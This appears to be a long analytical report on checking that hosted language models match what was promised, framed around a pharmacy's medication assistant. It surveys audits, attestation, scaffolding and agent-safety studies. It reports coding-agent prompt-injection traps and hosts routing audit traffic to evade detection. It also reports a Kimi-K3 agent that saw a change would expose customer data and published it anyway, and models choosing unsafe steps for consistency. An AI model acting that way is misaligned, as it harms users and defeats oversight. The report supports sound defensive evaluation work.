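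Neither measure is enough on its own. Every call from Groq was valid, but Groq too often made calls at the wrong time or failed to make them. Before its repair, the vLLM copy attempted only 248 calls, of which 218 were valid, a schema accuracy of 88%. After the repair, its schema accuracy was 76%, so that measure alone would have ranked the broken version higher.

The cluster between 72% and 76% includes the two plain engines. With about 1,266 calls, chance can move a score by roughly 2.5 points either way, so most of these six scores are indistinguishable. vLLM's account suggests a common cause. The model sometimes calls a tool that the current request doesn't offer. Moonshot's service has a component called the Enforcer that blocks the tokens for such calls, and vLLM had no equivalent at the time. Some of the hosts at 72% may therefore have been serving the published weights faithfully,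 while Moonshot's 100% came partly from software around the model. The buyer and the host should specify in their contract whether "Kimi K2" includes that software.

Scores for K2 Thinking, tested the same day, varied less, from 83.05% to 100%. The lowest-scoring host, Chutes, made 3,657 tool calls, while Moonshot's service made 1,958. Moonshot sells the service it uses as the reference, so it gains when other hosts look bad. But it has published the test program and half of the requests, so a host that disputes its score can rerun much of the test.

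In 2026, Moonshot released a successor, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, along with its K2.6 model. It has six checks:

| Check | What it is meant to catch |
|---|---|
| Pre-verification | Sampling settings that the host fails to enforce; a host must pass before the rest begins |
| OCRBench | Faults in handling images, in a five-minute test of reading text |
| MMMU Pro | Faults in preparing varied images for the model |
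| AIME2025 | Memory bugs and quantization damage that show up only in long answers |
| K2VV ToolCall | The two tool-call faults above |
| SWE-Bench | Failures in full programming tasks |

A complete run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight NVIDIA H20 chips each. Moonshot gives target scores from its own Kimi service, such as 98.4 on the AIME2025 math problems, and offers hosts early access to new models so they can find faults before customers do. Outsiders can't rerun the programming check because Moonshot hasn't released it. Moonshot also promised a public leaderboard of hosts, but it isn't clear that one has appeared.

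### Three bugs on Anthropic's servers

The pharmacy could still face these problems with a closed model, whose weights only the developer and its chosen hosts have. The three bugs that made Claude worse in the summer of 2025 affected a closed model that its own developer was running. Anthropic resolved the incident and published a technical account on September 17, according to its *Model output quality* (2025).

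The routing bug sent ordinary requests to servers set up for an upcoming feature, a million-token context window (the text a model can take in at once). Anthropic estimates that it affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests from August 5. A routine load balancing change on August 29 increased that share, which peaked at 16% two days later. About 30% of the people using Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. A small share of misrouted requests can affect many users because each user sends many requests. If 1% of messages are misrouted at random, someone who sends 36 has a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted (1 − 0.99^36 ≈ 0.30). Anthropic's routing was also "sticky", so a user whose request went to a wrong server tended to stay on it.

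For the same model, the misrouted share of requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI.

On August 25, a faulty setting went live on the Anthropic servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so a few people who asked questions in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the reply. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for three days and Sonnet 4 for eight.

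The compiler bug affected how the TPU software found the highest-scoring tokens. The software used an approximate method to save time, and for some batch sizes the compiler turned this into code that returned completely wrong tokens. A December 2024 workaround for a separate rounding problem had masked the bug. Engineers removed the workaround in late August because they thought they had fixed the cause of the rounding problem. After that, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the bug could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. It has since switched to the exact method, which is slightly slower.

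Anthropic gives several reasons why it took weeks to find the faults. Its evaluations didn't pick up what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The bugs overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms, which looked like random variation. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change. Anthropic now plans to run quality tests continuously on the servers that customers use.

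Privacy controls also slowed the search, because engineers couldn't freely read the conversations they needed to reproduce the bugs, especially those that users hadn't reported. The pharmacy's privacy promise is stricter, so if its model degrades, it will have to find out from test traffic and customers' complaints.

### Audits that need only the returned text

An outside auditor can rarely tell much from one reply, because many models could have written it. Auditors therefore collect many replies and compare their statistics with those of replies from a trusted copy of the promised model.

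Model equality testing, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin introduced in 2025, sends the same prompts to the host and to the trusted copy. The auditor measures how similar two replies are, for example by counting the positions where they have the same token, and calculates

MMD² = (average similarity within the host's replies) + (average similarity within the trusted replies) − 2 × (average similarity between the two groups)

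If the host and the reference copy run the same model, a reply from one is as similar to a reply from the other as two replies from the same source are to each other, and the test result is close to zero. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) reports that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models were incompatible with the published weights under this test.

Bruckner's own method relies on language models being bad at choosing randomly. When he asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 all thirty times, while Claude Sonnet 5's answers concentrated on 47. He asks ten such questions in four languages, compares the host's answers to each with the reference, and averages the results. His measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. A census of 165 models cost him $34.44. The method doesn't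 suit models that always reason before answering, because it needs an immediate response.

Zhang and colleagues use longer random strings, such as sequences of digits, in a system called IRIS. They train a classifier on replies from known models and count as a "tell" any reply that looks untypical of the promised one. The number of tells also gives an estimate of how much traffic the host diverts. If f is the share of tells in the audit, a the share an honest host would produce, and q the share the substitute would produce, the diverted fraction is

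ε = (f − a) / (q − a)

Suppose the promised model produces tells in 2% of its replies and the substitute in 80%. If an audit finds tells in 20 of 80 replies, or 25%, then the host is diverting about (0.25 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02) = 29% of requests to the substitute.

API-TAIL needs no special questions, but the auditor must have the promised model's weights. The auditor runs each returned reply through the model and records how surprising each token is. If s_t is the surprisal of token t (minus the logarithm of its probability), H_t the surprisal the model expects on average at that point and σ_t² its variance, the reply's score is

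z = Σ(s_t − H_t) / √(Σσ_t²)

A higher temperature makes all of a host's replies somewhat more surprising. The auditor removes this effect by finding the one temperature that brings the batch's total score closest to zero. Replies from another model still stand out, so the auditor counts the replies with z above 3. For short Qwen replies, the alarm goes off when more than 7 in 200 are above that threshold.

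Ventor-QTest measures the size of the deviation. Wu and colleagues sent twelve fixed prompts repeatedly to seven endpoints for a DeepSeek model, collected one token each time, and compared the frequencies Q with the probabilities P reported by DeepSeek's own service:

D(Q‖P) = Σ Q_i log(Q_i / P_i)

Wu and colleagues average this over the prompts and subtract the small positive value that chance would produce. DeepSeek's service scored −0.0007 against itself, while the six other hosts scored between 0.12 and 0.57. Because a host might deviate only occasionally, they also generate twenty sequences of 500 tokens on each endpoint and look for runs that are unusually far from the reference.

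The next table compares the budgets and results. Power is the share of cheating hosts that an audit catches.

| Audit | Requests to the host | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | 200–250 per test, ten tests per verdict | Flagged 11 of 31 Llama endpoints |
| Single-token fingerprints (Bruckner) | About 120, or about 600 for the full set | Error rate of 10.6%, or 7.3% for the full set, when another model answers everything |
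| IRIS (Zhang and colleagues) | 80 | Power of 85% when 30% of requests go to another model, for 218 of 272 pairs of models; 1.7% false alarms |
| API-TAIL (Mei and colleagues) | 200 | Power of 33% to 100% against the main substitutes at 10% of requests; at most 6.9% false alarms on 26 honest endpoints |
| Ventor-QTest (Wu and colleagues) | 600 single tokens and 20 long sequences | Flagged all six outside hosts and passed DeepSeek's own service |

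The results aren't directly comparable because the tests covered different kinds of cheating. IRIS's 85% also excludes 54 pairs of models that were too similar for the method, many of them closely related. This exclusion matters because a cheaper model from the same family is an obvious choice for a dishonest host.

### Why an honest host can look dishonest

Bruckner's 7.3% is an equal error rate, meaning that the audit rejects 7.3% of honest hosts and accepts 7.3% of dishonest ones. If 5 hosts in 100 cheat, the audit would catch 4 or 5 of them but also reject about 7 honest hosts, so most of the rejections would be wrong.

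Ordinary settings make false alarms more likely. Hosts add penalties that discourage repeated words, cut off unlikely tokens or insert their own system prompt, usually without documenting it. Mei and colleagues found that Qwen's own developer applies such a penalty. When they didn't include penalties among the settings they counted as honest, their audit flagged the developer's endpoint for substitution 27% of the time. It also flagged an endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones.

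Auditors can accept more settings as honest, but then they catch fewer cheating hosts. When Mei and colleagues recalibrated model equality testing to accept the same range of honest behavior as API-TAIL, a test with 200 requests caught none of the hosts that diverted 10% of their traffic. API-TAIL does better, but it counts some 4-bit versions as honest, and on short replies it rarely flagged endpoints that advertise 4-bit weights. API-TAIL would therefore probably clear a host that broke the pharmacy's requirement for 16-bit weights.

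The settings used to serve a substitute model can also hide it. With long replies and a quarter of requests diverted, API-TAIL detected an older Qwen release 98% of the time when it came from one host, but at most 7% of the time when it came from the developer's platform.

A real deviation may also make no difference to the customer. Bruckner found that 10 of 34 pairs of hosts serving the same model gave answers at least as far apart as some pairs of different models. Even GPT-4 differed noticeably between Microsoft's Azure and OpenAI. Wu and colleagues found little connection between their scores and accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, but they saw a possible effect on long tasks. The host with the most extreme runs passed 82.6% of the programming tasks that needed the least output, but only 13.6% of those that needed the most. However, longer tasks may be harder,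 and the gap between this host and the others didn't grow steadily with task length.

The pharmacy should therefore treat a failed audit as a reason to ask the host about its settings, and the contract should list those settings. An auditor who knows the exact configuration doesn't have to allow for dozens of others, so they can use a much stricter threshold.

### Rare and selective substitution

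An audit can detect a substitution only if at least one of its requests is diverted. If a host diverts 1% of requests at random, there is about a 13% chance that all 200 requests in an audit will reach the right model (0.99^200 ≈ 0.13). At 0.18%, the peak rate of Anthropic's routing bug on Bedrock, the chance is about 70%.

Even when the audit does meet a substituted reply, it has to recognize it. Zhang and colleagues show that the cost depends on whether the substitute produces replies that the promised model almost never would. In that favorable case, the number of requests needed to catch the host with probability 1 − δ is

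m = ln(1/δ) / (ε × q)

With q at 80% and a 95% chance of success, the auditor needs 13 requests when the host diverts 30% of traffic and 375 when it diverts 1%. If the two models' replies overlap heavily, the number of requests grows with 1/ε² instead. Going from 30% to 1% then takes 900 times as many requests, so an audit that needed 80 would need 72,000.

Even rare substitution matters to the pharmacy, because its dosing promise allows only 1 failure in 100,000 sessions. Suppose the host sends 1% of sessions to a cheaper model that approves an overdose in 1 of every 500 sessions it handles. That alone adds 0.01 × 0.002, or 2 failures in 100,000 sessions, twice the promised limit.

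If a host recognizes an audit, it can also send those requests to the promised model and everything else to the cheap one, and then no number of audit requests will reveal the switch. A request for a hundred random digits is easy to recognize, and so is a published test set like Moonshot's. Bruckner argues that auditors can keep rewording his everyday questions, but he hasn't yet tested whether the fingerprints still work after rewording. Zhang and colleagues also cite work in which researchers trained a weak model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint.

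The best defense is to make the audit look like ordinary customer traffic. The pharmacy already needs many test conversations for its dosing promise. It can send them through its ordinary account, with its usual system prompt and when customers are active, and score the replies as API-TAIL does. If the host can't tell these sessions from real ones, it can't serve customers a cheaper model without risking detection.

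### Methods that need the host's help

A host can offer better evidence of its honesty than its replies alone. The methods with the least overhead rely on records that someone else can check later. While a model writes, it produces large arrays of intermediate numbers called activations, which depend on the weights and the text. In a scheme such as TOPLOC, the host sends a compact fingerprint of these activations with each reply. A checker who has the weights can run the finished text through the model and compare the resulting activations with the fingerprint. This is faster than generating the text, because the model can process all the tokens at once, and the checker needs to do it only for a random sample of replies. The host must send each fingerprint before it knows which replies will be checked, which makes selective routing risky.

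The comparison needs some tolerance because chips round numbers differently even when the host is honest, so a small enough change to the weights could go undetected. A host could also have a cheaper model write the reply, then run the text once through the promised model to get genuine activations. To catch this, the checker must test whether the promised model would plausibly have chosen those words. The checker also has to read the conversation, so the pharmacy could allow these checks only on test conversations or those of volunteers.

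*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that relies on a different kind of help. Some services show a short summary of the model's reasoning next to its answer. An auditor gives each model a small add-on that makes its summaries favor a secret list of words, and later counts those words to tell which model wrote a summary. The method is convenient because the auditor needs only the published text and a key. But it verifies only the summary, so a host could use the promised model for the summary and a cheaper one for the advice about ibuprofen.

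Zero-knowledge proofs give the strongest evidence. The host publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights, which works like a hash, and attaches to each reply a mathematical proof that those weights produced it. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting a chip maker. Producing the proof takes far more computation than producing the reply, so this method is impractical for a busy chat service with a large model, though a host might prove a few disputed replies.

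Attested serving adds much less overhead. In the single-GPU test of OpenPcc, protected hardware typically slowed the model by only a few percent. Attestation covers every request if the measurements include the weights and settings. The pharmacy still has to trust the chip makers and whoever guards the data center. Attestation shows which program the server loaded, but not whether it calculated correctly. Anthropic's miscompiled code would have passed if its hash had been on the approved list, whereas a proof of the whole calculation, including the choice of each token, would have failed.

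Someone also has to confirm that the approved hash belongs to the promised model. For open weights, anyone can download the files and compute the hash. For a closed model, the developer could publish a hash or commitment with each dated version and require its hosts to attest to it. The pharmacy could then check, without seeing the weights, that the version it tested in March is still answering customers in June.

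## Testing the assembled product

Even if the host serves exactly the promised model, the developer's published safety results may not apply to the medication assistant. Developers usually produce these results by sending test questions straight to the model, without anyone else's scaffold, system prompt or tools, all of which the assistant has. Experiments from 2026 show that these additions, and the way the host serves the model, can make a product more or less safe, though some hardly matter.

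### One model in four setups

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave six models the same test questions in four setups. In the direct setup, the model received only the question. A ReAct scaffold let the model reason in steps and use simple tools such as a calculator. In a multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticized the first copy's answer, and the first could then revise it. A map-reduce scaffold split the question into parts, sent each part to a separate call of the model, and combined the results in a final call.

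The 2,617 questions came from four sets covering social bias, common misconceptions, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and whether the model refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. After exclusions, Gringras had 60,112 scored answers. On average, 75.9% of direct answers counted as safe, compared with 75.1% for ReAct, 75.0% for the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6% for map-reduce. The differences for ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold are within the 2 points that Gringras had decided in advance were too small to matter. The 7.3-point drop for map-reduce means about one extra unsafe answer in every 14.

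The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | Safe answers, direct | Change with ReAct | Change with multi-agent | Change with map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (three question sets) | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
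| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |

On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce changed the average by only 0.4 points, but it made Opus 4.6 worse by 16.8 points and Llama 4 better by 18.8. On misconceptions, the multi-agent scaffold raised the share of correct answers from 83.5% to 87.6%, while map-reduce lowered it to 64.2%. Map-reduce improved the refusal scores by 8.4 points on average. With map-reduce, GPT-5.2 refused far fewer harmless requests, but Llama 4 also refused fewer harmful ones (83.2%, down from 94.4%).

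Adding a critic can also introduce errors. On bias questions whose answer was in the accompanying passage, the multi-agent scaffold cut accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9%. In a related experiment, stern instructions to look for bias made models much more likely to say, wrongly, that the passage didn't give the answer. A pharmacy assistant with a critic might therefore tell customers to ask a doctor about things the label states plainly.

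Part of the map-reduce loss occurred because most of the test questions were multiple choice and the calls that handled the parts usually didn't see the options. When Gringras restored the options on 200 questions, four of five models recovered between 40% and 91% of their loss, and Llama 4 recovered none. The pharmacy shouldn't expect a 7.3-point drop, because its customers don't ask multiple-choice questions. But a scaffold that splits up a customer's message could lose other details, such as the number of tablets already taken.

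The scaffolds were simple and written for the study, and none of the questions were about doses. Opus 4.6 was one of the models tested and also helped build the test software, although the map-reduce loss was still 5.6 points without Opus 4.6. The choice of question set explained 15.1% of the variation in scores, and the choice of scaffold only 0.5%. The pharmacy therefore needs to test with its own questions about medicines as well as its own scaffold.

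### One sentence in the system prompt

Adding one sentence to a system prompt can reduce a model's safety more than adding a whole scaffold. In *History Anchors*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) gave 17 models 100 short scenarios from ten fields, including healthcare and finance. Each scenario listed three harmful decisions already taken and offered two safe and two unsafe next steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 never chose an unsafe step under a neutral system prompt, but they did so in 91% to 98% of scenarios when one added sentence asked for consistency with past behavior.

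Smaller models from the same companies changed much less. GPT-5.4 nano's rate of unsafe choices rose from 4% to 7%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 0% to 14%. Gemini 3.1 Pro already chose unsafe steps 76% of the time under the neutral prompt. The sentence had little effect by itself, since no model exceeded 8% when the earlier decisions were safe.

That makes the fault easy to miss. The pharmacy might add such a sentence to keep the assistant's tone steady, test it on fresh conversations and find nothing wrong. The fault would appear only after the assistant had made a mistake earlier in the conversation, for instance when a customer returns to a conversation in which it approved one tablet too many.

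The models in this experiment only picked an option from a list, with extended reasoning switched off. Rodríguez Salgado alone wrote the scenarios and judged the harm, and the percentages come from single runs. In another test with three harmful earlier decisions, Opus 4.7 chose unsafely about 70% of the time instead of 91%. Nobody has yet shown whether real conversation logs have the same effect, or whether a second sentence putting safety first would prevent it.

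### Coding agents that can do real harm

*V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong et al., 2026) tested coding agents, which edit files and run programs. A coding agent's scaffold is called a harness, and Claude Code and Codex are two well-known ones. Each of 212 tasks contained a trap, such as a malicious instruction in a project file. After the agent acted, a program checked whether the harm had occurred, for example whether a fake password had reached an outside server. Each task also had a harmless twin. If an agent couldn't reliably complete the twin, the task didn't count toward its safety score, so that an agent wouldn't look safe just because it was unable to do the task.

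They ran 51 combinations of 11 models and five harnesses, with four attempts at every task and every twin, or 51 × 2 × 4 × 212 = 86,496 trials. An agent failed a task if any of its four attempts did harm. These are the failure rates for six of the models:

| Model | Mini-SWE-agent | Codex | Claude Code | OpenCode | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 28.4% | 77.0% | 42.7% | 44.2% | 45.5% |
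| Qwen3.8-Max | 19.8% | 24.3% | 33.3% | 28.8% | 18.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.7% | not tested | 20.9% | 23.7% | 27.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.2% | not tested | 52.8% | 50.8% | 57.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 39.6% | 43.6% | 38.0% | 36.5% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 97.7% | 94.8% | 95.5% | 89.4% | 94.4% |

GLM-5.3 failed 28.4% of the tasks in one harness and 77.0% in another, though it completed 96.2% of the harmless versions of those tasks in both. No harness was safest for every model. Mini-SWE-agent was the safest of the five for GLM-5.3 but the least safe of those tested for both Claude models.

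Feng and colleagues compared individual tasks and concluded that the harness matters more for strong models than for weak ones. The overall rates support this less clearly. Kimi-K3's rate varied by about 7 points across harnesses, slightly less than Qwen3.5-4B's did, the weakest model. The harness made a moderate difference for most models, and GLM-5.3 is an extreme case.

Judging from the agents' logs, a harness may cause harm by instructing an agent to work autonomously. In one Codex run, Kimi-K3 wrote in its reasoning that a requested change would expose customers' data to anyone with a link, and it considered pausing. It then cited that instruction and published the change. In another run with the same instructions, it stopped.

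The failure rates come from agents running with the usual permission prompts turned off, so a careful user who had to approve each step might prevent some of the harm. Feng and colleagues adjusted the tasks during development until most of the traps worked on Qwen3.5-4B, which partly explains that model's very poor scores.

### Skills that are harmless alone

Many agents can load skills, which are packages of instructions and code that other people publish. Reviewers usually check skills one at a time, but as with vendor contracts, checking each part doesn't establish what the parts do together. A skill that only reads files may pass review, and so may one that only sends messages, but an agent with both can send private files to a stranger.

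In *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, Xie, Du and colleagues (2026) tested combinations of skills in a sealed environment and counted a failure only when something in that environment had changed. In one group of tests, skills that did almost no harm alone caused harm in up to 33.6% of trials when combined. In another, one skill's favorable report made a harmful action look legitimate, and the attack succeeded in more than 96.5% of trials on four of five models. In a third, advice from one skill raised the rate of risky approvals from 15.7% to 27.0%. Xie and colleagues designed these cases to expose the problem, so the figures don't show how often it occurs in practice.

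*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) looked for dangerous combinations among 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public registry. Of these, 651 passed an individual check, which gives 211,575 possible pairs. An automatic scanner flagged 22.25% of the pairs for having a forbidden combination of abilities. Based on a human audit of 200 flagged combinations, the paper estimates that only 18.2% of the scanner's hits were real risks, which would be roughly 4% of all pairs.

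Wang and colleagues then tested whether models would use one such combination to download and run an untrusted program. Claude Haiku 4.5 started to do so in all 39 trials where the user asked directly, Opus 4.7 stopped after the download, and Sonnet 4.6 refused. However, when they kept the request the same and varied the installed skills, models complied most often with no skills installed, doing so in 17 of 18 trials. Whether an agent did what its skills allowed depended on how readily the model complied.

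The pharmacy can deal with much of this risk by limiting the assistant's permissions. An assistant that can read a customer's prescription history doesn't also need to send email in the same session. Removing that ability protects the customer whichever model is running.

### Does batching change refusals?

Batching requests can change a model's wording. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether it also changes what a model refuses. The first experiment used three small models with the sampling temperature at zero. Under automatic scoring, 0.51% of the safety results changed with the batch, compared with 0.14% of results on ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions. But Kadadekar read 63 of the apparent changes and found that only 17 were real. Most of the others were refusals in different words. This reduced the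 estimated rate to about 0.16%.

A larger experiment with 15 models found no general tendency for batching to affect safety more than other abilities. The share of safety results that changed ranged from 0% to 2.39%, and models whose wording changed more also tended to switch more often between complying and refusing. In total, 159 answers changed from compliance to refusal and 81 changed the other way, so batching made these models slightly more likely to refuse.

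Kadadekar also checked whether it matters which other customers' requests are in the batch. The experiment found no overall effect, but it could have detected only a change of 4.7 points or more, and Kadadekar could confirm in only 22.1% of cases that the requests had shared a batch. Of the 31 answers that changed direction, 28 became less safe, but 31 answers are too few to settle the question.

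The last experiment reran 55 suspect answers from the first experiment. On the standard vLLM engine, 22 of them changed depending on the batch. None changed in a deterministic mode that makes the arithmetic independent of batch size, so that mode removes the problem for these small models on this engine.

The 0.16% rate is low, but the pharmacy's dosing promise allows only 0.001%. The two figures measure different things, because Kadadekar counted changes in both directions on tests of refusal and bias, not overdoses. Still, the pharmacy should run its tests at realistic traffic levels instead of sending one question at a time to an idle server.

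### Is 4-bit rounding worse than random noise?

Quantizing a model to 4 bits changes nearly all its weights slightly. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, asked whether the resulting changes in safety come from the particular rounding errors or would follow from any disturbance of the same size. Kaya compared the 4-bit copies of two small models with copies in which the errors had been shuffled or replaced by random noise of equal size:

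| Model and test | Original | 4-bit copy | Change | Average change with random errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B: continues into harmful content after a compliant opening | 18.0% | 24.2% | +6.2 | +0.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B: complies with prompts designed to defeat its safety training | 45.0% | 34.8% | −10.3 | −1.1 |

So rounding shifted both models more than random errors did on average, but in opposite directions. A third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change. Random errors could still shift an individual copy by a large amount. The six random copies of Llama-3.2-3B ranged from 7.3 points less compliant to 6.5 points more.

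The 4-bit copy of Llama also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests written in the same style, so its change wasn't purely a gain in safety either. Such refusals would annoy a customer with a legitimate but oddly worded question.

After correction for the number of tests, neither the 8-bit copies nor the copies in Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit format, showed a significant change. A rule against 4-bit weights would therefore exclude some copies that behave like the original. Ordinary quality checks can miss copies that behave differently. When Kaya applied only half of Llama's rounding error, the model predicted text almost as well as the original but complied 5.8 points less often.

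The three models were small, and Kaya cut off their replies at 128 tokens. The size of the Qwen effect is also uncertain. Reading replies without knowing which copy had written them, Kaya counted as harmful many that the automatic grader had missed. By Kaya's labels, the increase was 19.4 points, with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 33.4.

### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Suppose the pharmacy tests its finished assistant in 3,000 independent sessions and finds no overdose. As with the 300,000 sessions in its dosing promise, the result sets a limit on the failure rate p. The limit is the rate at which n sessions in a row would be clean only 5% of the time:

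(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With n = 3,000, p is about 0.1%, so the pharmacy can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1 session in 1,000 goes wrong. If it finds one overdose, the limit rises to about 0.16%, and if it finds two, to about 0.21%.

The limit the pharmacy calculated applies only to the configuration and mix of questions it tested. Suppose 30 of the 3,000 sessions were about children's syrup. Even with no failures in those 30, the failure rate for syrup questions could be as high as 9.5%. If a winter flu wave then raises the share of syrup questions from 1% to 20% of traffic, the overall failure rate could reach about 2%, twenty times the pharmacy's limit.

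The tests also have to be independent. If the pharmacy writes 100 questions and rewords each one 30 times, the 30 versions tend to pass or fail together. With a correlation of 0.5 between versions of the same question, the standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + 29 × 0.5 = 15.5. The 3,000 sessions are then equivalent to about 194 independent ones, and the limit rises to about 1.5%.

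Grading errors matter as well. A grader that catches only half of all overdoses doubles the limit to 0.2%.

Detecting a change in the failure rate takes more tests than setting an upper limit on it. To have an 80% chance of noticing that an update has doubled the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, the pharmacy would need about 23,500 sessions before the update and as many after it.

### Too many configurations

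The assistant doesn't have just one configuration. With made-up but modest numbers, the pharmacy might count:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Model version (current and backup) | 2 |
| Combination of chip and precision at the host | 3 |
| Version of the inference engine | 4 |
| System prompt | 5 |
| App version still in use | 6 |
| Photo reader, prescription history and reminders, each on or off | 8 |

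That makes 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 8 = 5,760 configurations, before counting differences between phones. At 3,000 sessions each, the pharmacy would need 17.28 million sessions. Reading them at a minute each would take 288,000 hours, or about 144 people working for a year. The actual target of 1 overdose in 100,000 sessions would require a hundred times as many sessions.

If every configuration failed in exactly 1 session in 1,000, about 5% of them, or nearly 290, would still pass by chance. To be 95% confident about all of them at once, the pharmacy would need about 11,700 clean sessions for each.

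One solution is for the pharmacy to pin the model version, engine, settings and prompt, test that combination thoroughly and serve nothing else. Attestation can confirm that the host keeps to its part of this configuration. But every security patch and model retirement forces a new round of tests, so the pharmacy has to budget for those from the start.

The pharmacy could also test only the worst configurations, but it first has to find them. The experiments give little reason to trust a guess, since the same scaffold made one model more sycophantic and another less, and the worst harness for one model was the best for another. To search with less testing, the pharmacy can run a short test on a set of configurations in which every pair of options appears together at least once. Here, that takes at least 6 × 5 = 30 configurations and usually not many more. It can then test the worst performers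 properly. The search could still miss a fault that needs three conditions at once, such as Rodríguez Salgado's effect, which required the added sentence, a harmful history and a susceptible model.

The most useful choice is a final check that the pharmacy controls. The app already blocks replies that name a dose above the label. The pharmacy could go further and prevent the model from writing doses at all. The model would identify the product and the question, and ordinary code would insert the dose from the label. If the code couldn't match a reply to an approved form, the customer would see the label text and a suggestion to call a pharmacist.

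Programmers can test that code thoroughly, and it doesn't change when the host updates its engine. The code still depends on the model to identify the right product and on the customer to report tablets already taken. Some customers will also get a less helpful answer. If the check wrongly blocks 2% of good replies, a million sessions a day would produce 20,000 such answers. This is acceptable for questions about overdoses. The pharmacy should combine the check with a frozen configuration and use the short search to decide which configuration to freeze.

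### Attaching a score to a model

If the pharmacy hires an outside auditor to run the tests, customers and regulators have to believe that the published score belongs to the model in use. The developer may not want to share the model's weights with the auditor, and the auditor may not want to share its questions with the developer, who could train the model to pass the tests.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes running the test inside a trusted execution environment that neither the developer nor the auditor controls. Both first check the environment's attestation. The developer then sends its encrypted weights, and the auditor sends its encrypted questions and test program. The environment decrypts them, runs the test and releases only the overall score. It also signs a statement linking the score to the hashes of the weights, questions and test program,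 and publishes the statement in a transparency log.

When a customer uses the model, it runs in another trusted environment, which compares the hash of its weights with the one in the log and stops if they differ. Each answer can carry a signed statement linking it to the question, the model and the model's score. A customer who gets a dangerous answer could show that statement to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

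Schnabl and colleagues tried this on Amazon's Nitro system with a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B, using 500 prompts from each of three test sets. The protected copy answered 51.4% of general knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for a 16-bit copy on an ordinary GPU. It gave toxic replies 2.4% of the time, compared with 2.6% for the 16-bit copy. The prototype had to run on CPUs and produced only 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on the GPU. At that speed, one machine would take more than six months to produce 300,000 replies of 100 tokens. Each token cost about 48 times as much as on the GPU. Protected GPUs should greatly reduce this overhead, which Schnabl and colleagues expect to fall to around five times.

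The method prevents a developer from serving a different model from the one audited, whether deliberately or by mixing up versions. It doesn't improve the test itself. A clean run on 500 prompts is still consistent with a failure rate of 0.6%, and a signed score on general knowledge doesn't measure how well the model answers questions about ibuprofen. Everyone also has to trust the hardware maker, in this case Amazon.

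The proposal looks too permissive in one respect. To save memory, it lets a developer audit a quantized copy and serve the full model, with a signed record that the copy was made from that model. Schnabl and colleagues treat the copy's score as a valid approximation of the full model's. But Kaya's results show that a 4-bit copy can refuse requests noticeably more or less often than its original, so the pharmacy should insist on an audit of the exact weights that will be used to answer its customers.

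The audit would also have to cover more than the weights. The pharmacy could ask the auditor to include its system prompt, scaffold and dose check in the test, so the signed score applies to the whole assistant. But the prompt and the dose check run in the app on the customer's phone, which the server's attestation doesn't cover.

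## What Android shows about promises across many manufacturers

The pharmacy's prompt and dose check run on whatever Android phone the customer owns. Its privacy promise applies only to unmodified phones that still get security updates, so the pharmacy needs to know which phones those are. Google has published a list of Android security fixes every month since August 2015, but it can deliver most of them directly only to its own Pixel phones. It depends on manufacturers, chipmakers and carriers to get them to other phones.

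### The route of a security fix

The chipmaker owns the software that runs a phone's cellular modem, so it fixes bugs in that software and sends the fixes to the phone manufacturers. Google's engineers fix bugs in Android itself. Linux's developers fix bugs in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and publish the corrected code, which Google later merges into Android's version of the kernel.

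Google lists fixes in the monthly Android Security Bulletin. Manufacturers and chipmakers get notice at least a month before publication, according to Google's *Android Security Bulletin—July 2025* (2025). Each manufacturer merges the fixes into its own versions of Android and tests the result. A carrier may also have to approve the update for phones sold under its brand, and the customer still has to install it.

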